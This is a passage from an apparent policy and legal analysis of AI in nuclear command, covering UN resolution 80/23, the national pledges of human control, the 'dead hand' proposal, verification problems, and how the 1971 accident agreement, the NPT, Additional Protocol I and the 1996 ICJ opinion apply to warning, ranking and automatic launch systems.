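Critics of these pledges point out that none of them is binding between states and that their main terms have no agreed meaning. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. A government can therefore decide for itself what its pledge means and change that interpretation without telling anyone.

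Mennesson and Harjani accept that resolution 80/23 is not binding and leaves much undefined, including what counts as control or oversight. They value it as a first step that gives states a shared reference point and a place to continue discussions. Su and colleagues similarly want governments to turn their broad agreement into principles, then into safety standards and testing requirements, starting with goals they can reach soon.

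Some evidence supports this hope. The US promise has survived the change from Biden to Trump, and India and Russia added their own statements in 2026. It is also easier to ask a government what it meant by a public promise than to persuade it to make one in the first place.

The voting record is less encouraging. Eight states, probably including at least some with nuclear weapons, voted against a paragraph that put the subject on the next year's agenda. Nuclear-armed states had little reason to resist that paragraph if they only wanted more time to agree on terms. Seven governments may also have been able to make similar promises only because the promises were vague, which let each government sign up without describing its command system or giving up a program.

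A precise version of the rule would have to name the steps that people must carry out. States could agree, for example, that two officers must examine the sensor data behind any attack warning before it reaches the leader, that the leader must see the options in a sequence people have approved, and that a person must authenticate each launch order after the warning arrives. The first two requirements would limit how officers use A and B, respectively, and the third would exclude C even if a leader had switched it on beforehand. States could adopt all three without defining an autonomous weapon.

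The United States and China would be the natural pair to start with, since both have already endorsed the same statement on human control. They could work on a rule in the AI dialogue they announced in September 2026, if they put nuclear launch on the agenda. They could agree on what a person must do before a launch without revealing their software.

Checking compliance would be much harder. ORF reports that non-nuclear states worry about the difficulty of verifying how far nuclear-armed states have integrated AI. An inspector can count missile silos, but would learn little about A from seeing the building that houses it. To check whether officers really examined each warning, a rival would need access to their procedures and records, which are among nuclear-armed states' most closely guarded secrets.

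## The view that national policy is enough

Seven nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control over nuclear use, yet none of them voted for the General Assembly's resolution 80/23 on the subject. They hold that each government should decide for itself how people and machines share the work of nuclear command. Those that explained their votes mostly defended a right to set their own rules, which matters more for A and B than for C, the automatic launch system. None of them asked for the freedom to build C.

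### What governments said when they refused

France spoke for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States on 31 October 2025. France's *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025) contains one objection to the nuclear text, that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three countries did not say which benefits they meant. The statement then repeats their 2022 promise of human control and involvement.

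Other governments made the same complaint but voted differently. Australia wanted more about the opportunities of AI but still voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland also voted in favour, though it said the text could have included more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. The three allies probably had other reasons for voting no.

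The United States gave a fuller reason when it opposed resolution 80/58, the separate text on military AI in general. In its *Explanation of vote after the vote*, the Trump administration promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared a global regime with centralised control over "a critical technology" and over American forces, and argued that such a regime would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It also claimed that the Pentagon had a policy on autonomous weapons before any other country's armed forces did. The statement does not mention nuclear command, but an objection to any UN control over AI would cover AI used there.

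Neither resolution gave the UN control over anything. Resolution 80/58 set up three days of informal talks, and Mexico told the committee that the nuclear resolution created no new process and cost nothing. The United States was objecting to what such resolutions might lead to.

It said it would welcome discussion outside the UN, but that route has had problems too. In 2023 the United States led a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. According to Su and colleagues, the United States left out a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons when it sought other countries' support. Officials from states without nuclear weapons had questioned the sentence, and some worried in private that it might make using nuclear weapons seem legitimate as long as a human gave the order.

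Russia argues that existing law is enough for autonomous weapons. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the September 2026 preparatory talks, it says that the laws of war fully apply to weapons that use AI and that such weapons could even reduce harm. It had opposed the nuclear resolution on different grounds. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia thought it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from the wider strategic balance, and wanted the discussion to take place mainly among states that have nuclear weapons. It also called the resolution premature, arguing that states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any declaration would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

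Russia is right that the terms are vague, since the existing formulas for human control lead to different conclusions about A, B and D. But Russia's own 2026 pledge is just as vague, and Russia also opposes putting undefined terms into international texts. If a term can be kept out of texts, and talks about it postponed, because it is undefined, states outside the nuclear group will never get a definition.

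India (2025) abstained, saying that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, that AI might improve nuclear command, and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. Like Russia, it thought some concepts needed more discussion. News On AIR (2026), the Indian public broadcaster's news service, reports that India also has a national framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy, based on reliability, safety and transparency.

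Pakistan abstained for nearly the opposite reason. According to RSIS, it considered the resolution too narrow because it left out nuclear risks from AI beyond command systems. Pakistan also complained that the text ignored differences in how states run their command systems and how much they reveal about them. Only this second complaint supports leaving the matter to each state, since the first would support a broader international rule. RSIS describes China's reasons as similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states, without giving details.

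Mexico had already softened the resolution during the consultations. According to the UN transcript, Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back". The sponsors could probably have won over Japan with a paragraph on benefits. It is much less clear that any wording would have satisfied the United States, which objected to the UN's role, or Russia, which objected to the timing and the forum.

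### The reasons from deterrence

A state deters a nuclear attack by convincing its enemies that it could retaliate even if they struck first. Governments therefore worry about any rule that might expose or slow their command systems, or limit their response to a devastating attack.

Secrecy matters because an enemy could exploit the technical details. If a rival knew exactly which signals A treated as an attack, it could try to disguise a real attack as a test. If it knew where A's training data came from, it could tamper with that data. Su and colleagues cite a dialogue between Chinese and American experts that listed cyber espionage against nuclear command as a danger to stability, even when the spies only want information. A rule requiring states to publish technical details would make such spying easier.

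However, a government can say who makes a decision without revealing how its software works. In 2003, India published an outline of its nuclear command, in which only a political council can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and an executive council provides advice. The United States has described the approval of its nuclear plans and the advisory role of senior officials. Both governments evidently thought they could safely reveal these details. Although secrecy is a good reason to keep A's code and data private, it is a weak reason to reject a rule that a person must authorise every launch.

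Defenders of AI in nuclear command usually have better warning in mind. Software can search large amounts of sensor data faster than officers can, which might leave a leader more time to think. Most public discussion concerns false alarms, but Su and colleagues point out that governments also fear their sensors will miss a fast or stealthy strike. A state with that fear may adopt AI sooner and more widely, and it would not want a rule that treated AI as suspect from the start.

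None of the main formulas for human control would ban AI used for early warning. The benefits of better warning are therefore an argument against a ban on AI in nuclear command, but resolution 80/23 did not propose such a ban.

The fear of losing the leadership or the weapons in a first strike is harder to answer. In May 2025 an Indian cruise missile hit an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. AI may also help an attacker find submarines and missile launchers that move by road. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared this. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, raised a similar worry about American submarines.

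A state in this position might want to automate part of its response, but it has other options. The Livermore report recommended missiles that can move by road. A state can also build more silos or plan to launch on warning, though launching on warning makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

This fear is also a poor argument for leaving everything to national policy, because each state's policy depends on what it thinks its rivals are doing. Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind may lead a state to automate more. If two governments each prefer to keep people in charge but suspect the other of automating, both may adopt automated systems that neither wanted. An agreement could help them avoid this if each had some reason to believe the other.

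Some national restraint may also be temporary. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He said his forces had not yet fully studied the AI they were introducing, even for routine tasks. That reason would weaken as the technology improved.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

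Two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, went further in response to the fear of a first strike than any government does in public. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks in August 2019, they argued that the United States might need an automatic response system based on AI. "Dead Hand" is the nickname of Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system.

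Lowther and McGiffin's main premise was "attack-time compression". Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and other new weapons would leave less time between the first warning and the first explosion. Eventually a president might not have time to receive a warning, consider it and send an order, and an enemy who noticed this might be tempted to strike first. They therefore suggested a system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct the nuclear forces.

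This is close to C. The president would still decide, but before the attack and without knowing what would happen. If the system chose among several prepared responses according to the kind of attack, it would probably also count as selecting targets under the Geneva text and the Pentagon's directive. If it had only one fixed response, it might fall outside both definitions.

The premise about time is open to challenge. Faster missiles threaten silos, bombers on the ground and the leadership in Washington, but they pose little threat to submarines at sea, so a president could still absorb an attack and respond later, as Chambers and colleagues argued. In case the president is dead by then, a state can give launch authority to a successor or to surviving officers, as the Soviet Union reportedly did with Perimeter.

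A more serious problem is the harm a false alarm could do. An automatic system would help only in the rare case where an attack was real and nobody was left to answer it. But it would have to avoid mistakes every day it was switched on, including during a crisis, when sensors might be damaged and an enemy might be attacking the computers. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, strongly favoured military AI but said in September 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

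Lowther and McGiffin argued for their idea again in March 2024, in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in the same magazine. The US government has not adopted the idea, and its promise to keep a human in the loop excludes it. But that promise is only national policy, so a later president who agreed with them could withdraw it. Congress's 2025 statement on "positive human actions" is weaker than a ban. People who think national policy is enough have to accept that it could one day permit C.

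### Can anyone check a rule on software?

Even a government that dislikes C might refuse to sign a rule against it because it could not tell whether its rivals were complying. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases and count missiles and warheads. Software is much easier to hide. Engineers can copy it, store it elsewhere and change it overnight, so an inspector who had read the code would not know what was running the next day. A state could also wait until a crisis to install the automatic trigger.

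Inspectors would need deep access to the command network to rule this out, and they would learn from it how to attack the network. No nuclear-armed state is likely to agree. In the same 2025 session, the United States and Russia opposed even a UN group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, a more familiar problem. The United States objected to the cost, though it said it shared the goal. Russia said it would take no part and would give the group's work no weight in later negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript.

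Sceptics have some historical support. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a very large scale. A nuclear rule without inspections might likewise restrain honest governments while others cheated.

However, nobody can check the national promises either. In the speech explaining its abstention, India described halts to the production of nuclear bomb material as "voluntary, reversible and not verifiable", and it preferred a treaty for that reason. The same description fits India's promise that humans will make its nuclear decisions.

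National promises are also easy to reword. The United States repeated the phrase "all actions critical to" in October 2025 but had dropped it from its pledge by May 2026, without needing anyone's agreement.

The difficulty of checking compliance would favour national policy only if an international rule placed an extra burden on honest states. A ban on C would add very little burden, because the seven governments that have made promises already say, in one form or another, that humans will decide. A detailed rule on A or B might add more, because it could slow down a state that followed it while a rival ignored it, and neither would know what the other was doing.

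### What a state could show

States could still give each other some evidence without opening their networks. Su and colleagues propose confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion without proving compliance. These include shared testing standards, hotlines for incidents involving AI, and national declarations on AI in nuclear forces, perhaps endorsed by the UN Security Council. They also want reviews of how nuclear systems might fail, like the one the United States began in 2022, to cover AI model failures.

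Some states that resist binding rules accept the idea of sharing information about national practice. In September 2026 the United States told the Geneva talks that voluntary exchanges about how states follow the laws of war with autonomous weapons would build confidence. India wanted a forum where governments could compare how they carry out agreed principles. Both were discussing autonomous weapons, not nuclear command, but similar exchanges could cover how officers test and supervise A.

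The table compares what different kinds of evidence could reveal about C and B.

| Evidence | Could it show that C is absent? | Could it say anything about B? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual steps and physical interlocks | Partly, for the launchers that visitors see | No |
| Published doctrine | No, but it gives insiders something to compare with practice | A little, if it says who advises the leader and how |
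| Exchanges on failures and testing | Hardly | Yes, about its known errors and how its users check it |
| Joint exercises | No | A little, about whether people question a ranking |
| Monitoring of AI chips | No | Hardly, because B might need few chips |
| Reports from insiders | Possibly | Possibly |

Manual steps offer the best evidence about C. An interlock physically prevents an action until someone does something, such as turning a key. If a missile cannot fire until two people turn keys that no computer can turn, software alone cannot launch it. A state could demonstrate this to foreign visitors without showing them any code.

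The demonstration would be most convincing where a crew works beside the missile. On a submarine, sailors have to prepare the boat and its missiles before a launch. A US silo has no crew, and officers fire its missile remotely from an underground centre. Visitors who saw keys in that centre might still not know whether another launch route existed. Perimeter's command rockets were meant to provide such a route. To rule out C, the interlock would have to block every route to the missile, and the state would have to show that it had not removed the device after the visit.

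We can't learn anything about B from the interlocks, because the crew turns the same keys whether the president chose an option after a long discussion with advisers or took the first one on a machine's list.

Published doctrine can be useful even though it takes little effort to issue and is easy to falsify. If a government says publicly that no software ranks nuclear options for its leader, officers, legislators and journalists have a clear claim to test. They don't have one if the government promises only "human control", because almost any arrangement would satisfy that. Su and colleagues suggest starting with a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, partly because no state is thought to operate one yet. They add that the ban might need to include vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that states could not avoid it by calling a system conventional. Such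 a ban would cover the version of D that chooses its own target, but it would not affect B.

**Exchanges on failures and testing** would reveal the most about B. Governments could describe how often a test version recommended an option that experts rejected, or how they train advisers to challenge a ranking, without revealing the options. Nuclear-armed states have shared safety ideas before. Su and colleagues cite cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. Each state would choose which failures to disclose, so the exchange would show that it had considered certain problems, but not that it had solved them.

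Joint exercises would let officers from two countries watch each other use decision-support software in a simulated crisis. They might learn whether advisers ask for the evidence behind the software's ranking and whether the leader ever departs from that ranking. But each side would use a mock-up of its software and behave well because the other was watching. An exercise could teach good habits, though it would be weak evidence of what either side does at home.

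Recent research on verifying AI agreements is of limited help here. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines rules for AI that runs on thousands of high-end chips. It considers security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A warning classifier or a program that ranks a few dozen options might run on a single server, which inspectors would not find by counting chips, and C might not need AI at all.

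The measures that rely on people could still apply. A modern version of C would need engineers, testers and maintenance crews, and any of them might talk, as former Soviet officers did about Perimeter. B would be easier to keep secret because it could be an update to software that a leader's staff already used. Few people would need to know that its list had begun to influence the choice.

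## Whether existing nuclear treaties and the laws of war already apply

The treaties that limit nuclear arsenals do not cover launch software, but other international law already restricts its use. A 1971 agreement obliges the United States and Russia to guard against accidental launches, and the laws of war apply to a nuclear attack even if a machine starts it. These rules restrict C, the automatic launch system, far more than A or B. Governments that want to leave launch software to national policy therefore have less freedom under international law than they usually assume.

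### What arms control counted

Arms control treaties have mostly limited objects that satellites can see and inspectors can count. A US-Soviet agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, and later treaties also limited warheads and bombers. New START was the last of them. Its text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), set these limits for each side:

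- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including those not deployed

The counting rules were also based on physical objects. Every warhead on a deployed missile counted, while a bomber counted as one warhead no matter how many it could carry. A new missile came under the treaty when it left the factory, and a new silo did so "when the silo door is first installed and closed".

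Software has no such moment, and counting copies of a program would not show how much damage a country could do. The negotiators wanted to limit that damage, and the number of warheads and missiles is a reasonable measure of it. Each party kept "the right to determine for itself the composition and structure" of its strategic weapons and could modernise them, so either could have installed A, B or C without exceeding a limit.

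Article VIII came closest to covering C. A party that decided its own actions might lead to "ambiguous situations" had to take steps to increase openness and predictability, which could include advance notice of "increased readiness". Switching on C during a crisis would have raised the force's readiness. However, each party judged for itself whether its actions might create ambiguity, and it could choose steps other than advance notice.

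Article V was more relevant to D, the nuclear-armed vehicle that steers itself. It allowed either party to raise a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a joint commission. The treaty's limits did not cover a torpedo like Russia's Poseidon, which is neither a ballistic missile nor a bomber. The United States could have raised Poseidon in the commission, but Russia would not have had to accept a limit on it.

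New START expired on 5 February 2026, after ten years and a five-year extension. Russia had suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data in 2023, and the United States had responded in kind. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps the two countries' strategic weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* notes that a week after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did. President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, which has resisted because its arsenal is much smaller.

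New START had no rules on launch software, so its expiry removed none, but it did end the treaty's data exchanges and inspections. The Federation of American Scientists expects planners on both sides to rely more on worst-case assumptions without them. Officers who know less about the other side's forces also have less to check A's warnings against.

### The 1971 agreement on accidental war

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* on 30 September 1971. In the U.S. Department of State's text, each side promises "to maintain and to improve, as it deems necessary," its existing technical and organisational arrangements against "accidental or unauthorized use" of its nuclear weapons. The agreement does not limit weapons, but launch software could easily be one of those technical arrangements, or could weaken them,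 so this is the closest thing to an existing rule on such software.

The agreement has no expiry date or withdrawal clause. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists it as in force in January 2020, and neither government is known to have ended it since. The two countries reaffirmed it in their later agreement to notify each other of missile launches (text reproduced in Russian Life, 2009).

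There is a fairly good case that C would breach Article 1. If C fired because of a sensor fault, the launch would be accidental in the ordinary sense, since nobody wanted to attack at that moment. The article covers accidental *or* unauthorised use, so C's owners could not defend the launch merely by saying that the leader authorised it by switching C on. The duty also concerns safeguards, so a state could breach it by installing C, before any launch. Crews who can question or refuse an order are an existing safeguard, and C would remove them.

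The main obstacle is the phrase "as it deems necessary", which can grammatically be read in two ways. If it applies only to the duty to improve safeguards, a state must at least maintain the ones it has. If it applies to both duties, each government decides for itself how much protection is enough, limited only by the general requirement to carry out treaties in good faith. Even then, a government would struggle to claim good faith if its own engineers had warned that C might fire by mistake.

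Later practice does little to clarify what the agreement allows. The Soviet Union put Perimeter, its retaliation system, into service while it was bound by the agreement, and the United States does not appear to have called this a breach. But Perimeter was secret at first, and it reportedly had a human crew.

Article 1 fits errors by A less well. If A misclassified a harmless launch as an attack and the leader retaliated, the leader would have authorised and intended the retaliation, and only the error in the information would be accidental. A broader reading is possible because the agreement's preamble refers to "every effort to avert the risk" of nuclear war, and guarding against accidental use is only part of that effort. The U.S. Department of State's introduction to the text supports this reading by including "a misinterpreted incident" among the possible causes of such a war, but the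 introduction is an American commentary that the Soviet Union never agreed to.

Even on the broad reading, a single false alarm would not show a breach, because no warning system is perfect. A government's case would be much weaker if it knew that A often raised false alarms and still removed the officers who checked its warnings.

Article 3 requires the two sides to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect "unidentified objects" or if there are signs of interference with those systems, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. An object that A could not classify would qualify. But if A confidently labelled a research rocket as an attack, its owners might not regard the object as unidentified and might never notify the other side. They could reduce this danger by treating every object as unidentified for the purposes of Article 3 until its classification was confirmed.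 If a government found signs that someone had tampered with A in a way that could cause a false alarm, the clause on interference would require it to tell its rival, even if it suspected the rival of the tampering.

C would make two further duties hard to fulfil. Article 2 of the 1971 agreement requires the owner of a nuclear weapon to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" it after an accidental or unexplained incident that might set it off. That is not possible with a ballistic missile already in flight. A US-Soviet agreement of 1973, which Russia Matters also lists as in force, requires the two sides to begin "urgent consultations" whenever there is a risk of nuclear conflict, but a system that launched within minutes of a trigger could leave no time for them.

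If one side suspected a breach of the 1971 agreement, it could ask for consultations under Article 7. The agreement does not provide for a court or inspections.

### France, Britain, India and Pakistan

The Soviet Union made similar agreements with France and Britain, and India and Pakistan later made their own. The agreement with France is an exchange of letters dated 16 July 1976, published as the *Agreement on Prevention of Accidental or Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1977).

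| Parties | Signed | What each side must guard against | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union | 1971 | Accidental or unauthorised use | In force in January 2020, with no known termination since |
| France and Soviet Union | 1976 | Accidental or unauthorised use | Probably in force, with no known termination |
| Britain and Soviet Union | 1977 | Accidental or unauthorised use | Probably in force, with no known termination |
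| India and Pakistan | 2007 | Accidents relating to nuclear weapons | Five-year terms, extended in 2012 and 2017, unclear since 2022 |

Russia took over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations, so it now owes this duty to three countries. The arguments about A and C are much the same under the French and British agreements.

The agreement between India and Pakistan is narrower because it covers accidents and does not mention unauthorised use. A mistaken launch by C would still be an accident relating to nuclear weapons, but a deliberate Indian or Pakistani launch after a false alarm from A would be harder to describe that way. The agreement also leaves out conventional missiles, even though a warning system might not be able to tell them from nuclear ones. In March 2022 an Indian missile landed in Pakistan after what India called a technical malfunction, and India did not publicly acknowledge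 the launch until two days later. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, so the duty to notify did not clearly apply.

China, Israel and North Korea have no known agreement of this kind with any rival. The United States and China have no such duty to each other, although both have promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The word "control" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

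Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises from transferring nuclear weapons, "or control over such weapons", to "any recipient whatsoever". One could argue that a leader who switches on C transfers control to a machine, and that "any recipient whatsoever" includes machines.

This is hard to fit with the rest of the treaty. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons make the matching promise not to receive them or control over them. The two articles describe a transfer from one party to another, and a machine cannot be a party. If a state's own computer could be a recipient, the timer in a bomb's fuse could be one too. C would also still belong to the state that built it, and that state's officers could switch it off.

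The treaty's history supports the same reading. In the 1960s the negotiators argued over "control" because the United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries in Europe, and the Soviet Union feared that West Germany might gain the power to fire them. The negotiators wanted to stop more governments from getting nuclear weapons, and C would not add to the number that have them.

Article I could still apply if someone outside the government gained power over the launch. If a nuclear-armed state bought C from a foreign company, and the company kept a remote connection through which it could trigger a launch, the company would be a recipient of control in the ordinary sense. The company could supply A or B without breaching the article, because neither program can fire anything.

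### The treaty that bans nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons covers all four example systems indirectly. It bans developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). A state that obeyed the treaty would have no missiles for system C to launch and no nuclear options for system B to rank.

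The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons binds only its 75 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. When governments adopted it in 2017, the United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement that they would reject any claim that it contributed to customary law. They wanted to count as persistent objectors, so that a customary ban on nuclear weapons could never bind them.

The treaty might still affect companies. Its parties must not help anyone "in any way" to do what it prohibits, and they must prevent such conduct by people or on territory under their control. Austria and Ireland are parties. If an Irish company wrote the code for another country's C, Ireland would have good reason to stop it, because the company would be helping that country use nuclear weapons. Whether warning software such as A counts as help is less certain, because it might also prevent a mistaken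 launch.

### The 1996 advisory opinion

The laws of war apply much more broadly than any of these treaties. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In July 1996 the judges unanimously concluded that any use must comply with the laws of war. The Court wrote that those laws apply to "all kinds of weapons", including "those of the future".

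The International Court of Justice held that using nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the laws of war, but it could not decide whether use would be lawful or unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this ruling, and the president's casting vote decided it. Three of the seven who voted against it did so because they thought using nuclear weapons was always unlawful.

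An advisory opinion does not bind states, but several nuclear-armed states accept the position in the unanimous part of this one. US guidance from 2013, for example, requires nuclear plans to apply the principles of distinction and proportionality.

The undecided part matters for C, which would presumably exist for such an extreme circumstance. Someone would have to determine whether the state's survival was at stake. C's owners could say that its conditions stand in for that judgement, as Perimeter's reportedly did by requiring both nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with the General Staff. Those conditions are about as close as sensors can come to detecting national destruction. But a limited attack that the country would survive could also cause several nuclear explosions and break the communications link.

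The judges agreed unanimously in the opinion that nuclear use is unlawful if it does not meet the UN Charter's conditions for self-defence, and the Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". If a government retaliated because A raised a false alarm, no armed attack would have occurred, and the retaliation would be illegal, at least on its face. Some lawyers would excuse a leader who made an honest and reasonable mistake. The law therefore applies to what a government does because of A, but it sets no standard for how accurate A has to be.

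### Who carries out the duties if C fires

Three duties from the laws of war apply to any attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to check the target and limit civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if they learn it would be unlawful.

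The ICRC stresses that the humans who "plan, decide upon or execute" an attack hold these duties and cannot delegate them to a machine. In a nuclear launch today, planners choose the targets, the president decides, and officers carry out the order. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in November 2017 that if a president gave an illegal order, he would tell the president it was illegal. C would leave only the planners and whoever switched it on, so nobody could object at the last moment before it fired.

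The people who remain would have to judge the attack in advance. The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because nobody can make a legal assessment after that. It points to the rules on landmines, some of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine. Anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must therefore assess every strike it might carry out while active. A version of C with a fixed target list might not be an autonomous weapon, but the same reasoning applies, since no person acts between activation and launch.

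Distinction would be the easiest duty to fulfil if C's targets were missile silos. The ICRC calls such targets military objectives "by nature", whose status changes little over time. An airport that the enemy might use for bombers would be a much worse target, because it could be purely civilian when C fired.

Proportionality is harder. The ICRC notes that the rule excludes speculative or hypothetical military advantage. A person who switches on C does not know whether or when a war will happen. Destroying a silo is useful if it still holds a missile, but C might fire after the enemy has launched all its missiles. The expected harm would also depend on the wind, which carries fallout, and on how many people had fled or taken shelter.

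As defenders of C can point out, existing war plans have the same problem. Staff officers calculate the effects of each option long before a crisis, and a president with a few minutes to decide would rely on their work. But the president can still ask whether anything important has changed, and an adviser can say that the silos are empty, while C could check only what its designers had thought of.

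The duty to cancel creates a further difficulty, because C would need to detect by itself that an attack had become unlawful. With a ballistic missile, the last chance to cancel comes just before launch. States could programme C to check certain facts, such as whether a silo had already fired, but it is hard to see how they could programme it to weigh the deaths of several hundred thousand civilians against the value of a target.

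If an attack begins at activation, a state that leaves C on for years in peacetime would be attacking its rival all that time, which seems strange. But if the attack begins only when C fires, nobody is there to make the judgements that the law requires. The simplest solution is to treat activation as the moment of decision without calling it an attack, though the person who switched C on would then have to assess a war that had not started.

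D raises fewer of these problems if it attacks warships far from land, because civilians are rare there and a carrier is a military objective by nature. If D chose a port city, the person who sent it would have to justify an enormous number of civilian deaths in advance. B keeps all the human roles, so the leader who uses it remains responsible for assessing whichever option he orders.

### Article 36 and advisory software

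Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons before using them. Under Article 36, a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

Russia, China, Britain, France and North Korea are parties to the Protocol. The United States, India, Pakistan and Israel are not, though the United States reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. The ICRC considers that every warring party's general obligation to respect the laws of war includes a duty to find out whether it can use a weapon lawfully. On that view, states outside the Protocol also need some kind of review.

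C would need a review because it includes the missiles it fires, and so would D. Lawyers disagree about A and B. Supporters of a broad reading point out that the drafters listed "means" and "method" separately from "weapon", so the words must cover something more. If software influences which targets an armed force attacks, using it is arguably a method of warfare. Supporters of a narrow reading reply that maps, radars and staff manuals also influence attacks, and would limit the article to things that cause harm or directly control something that does.

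The broad reading is more persuasive for B than for A. Choosing among targets is part of conducting an attack, and a reviewer could ask useful legal questions about B, such as whether it shows the expected civilian deaths for each option or ever ranks an unlawful option first. A reviewer of A would mostly ask how often it is wrong, which is important but more an engineering question than a legal one, unless a state planned to retaliate based on A's output alone.

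### The nuclear exceptions

Several nuclear-armed states have tried to exclude their nuclear weapons from the Protocol. The United States, which signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, stated its understanding at signing that the new rules "do not regulate or prohibit the use of nuclear weapons". Britain made a similar statement when it ratified in 1998, adding that the rules "introduced by" the Protocol apply only to conventional weapons. France went further when it joined in 2001, because its statement covers the Protocol's provisions in general, not only the new ones.

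The British and American statements leave the older customary law in place, including the rules of distinction and proportionality, which apply independently of the Protocol. Britain's statement also expressly preserves other rules that apply to other types of weapons. France's wording is broader, but it concerns only the Protocol and could not release France from customary law. None of the three governments can therefore use its statement to avoid the duties that make C so hard to justify.

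The statements matter more for Article 36, because the duty to review new weapons is widely seen as one of the Protocol's innovations. Britain could therefore argue that the article does not require it to review C or a nuclear-armed D. It would still have to make sure it could use them lawfully, but it could choose how to check.

Russia, China and North Korea made no such statement when they joined. On its face, Article 36 therefore requires them to review new nuclear weapons and the systems that fire them. They could respond that the negotiators of the 1977 text deliberately left nuclear weapons aside. The Court knew of this history in 1996 and declined to draw conclusions from it about whether using nuclear weapons is legal.

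To keep B outside the rules on autonomous weapons, a government like Britain's would say that B only advises and is not a weapon. But it might then be unable to rely on the exemption for nuclear weapons in its statement on the Protocol, because software that is not a weapon is not obviously a nuclear weapon. The government could still avoid a review by arguing that B is not a means or method of warfare, or that reviewing B would amount to regulating nuclear use. The second argument would fail for a version of B that ranked conventional and nuclear responses in one list, because the exemption would not cover the conventional options.

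## Whether a leader advised by a machine still makes the decision

The duties that the laws of war place on people achieve little if those people only confirm what a computer tells them. A rule against the automatic launch system would be enough if officers and leaders really check the advice they get, because someone would catch most of the errors that the warning and ranking systems make. But if their approval is often a formality, a false warning or a bad ranking could lead to a launch nearly as surely as the automatic system could, and the warning and ranking systems would need rules too.

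AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision, however the technology develops. It is probably right that a political leader will give the order. But if that leader retaliates because a screen shows 200 incoming missiles, the political decision depends on a warning that may be false.

### Three false alarms

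On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario got into the live US warning system, and screens at the air-defence command in Colorado and at other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no launches, and judged the alarm false within minutes. By then, fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

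On 3 June 1980, US displays showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 200. The numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, which made officers suspicious, and the sensors detected no missiles. Bomber crews had already started their engines. A faulty computer chip had put 2s into a routine message that should have shown zero missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

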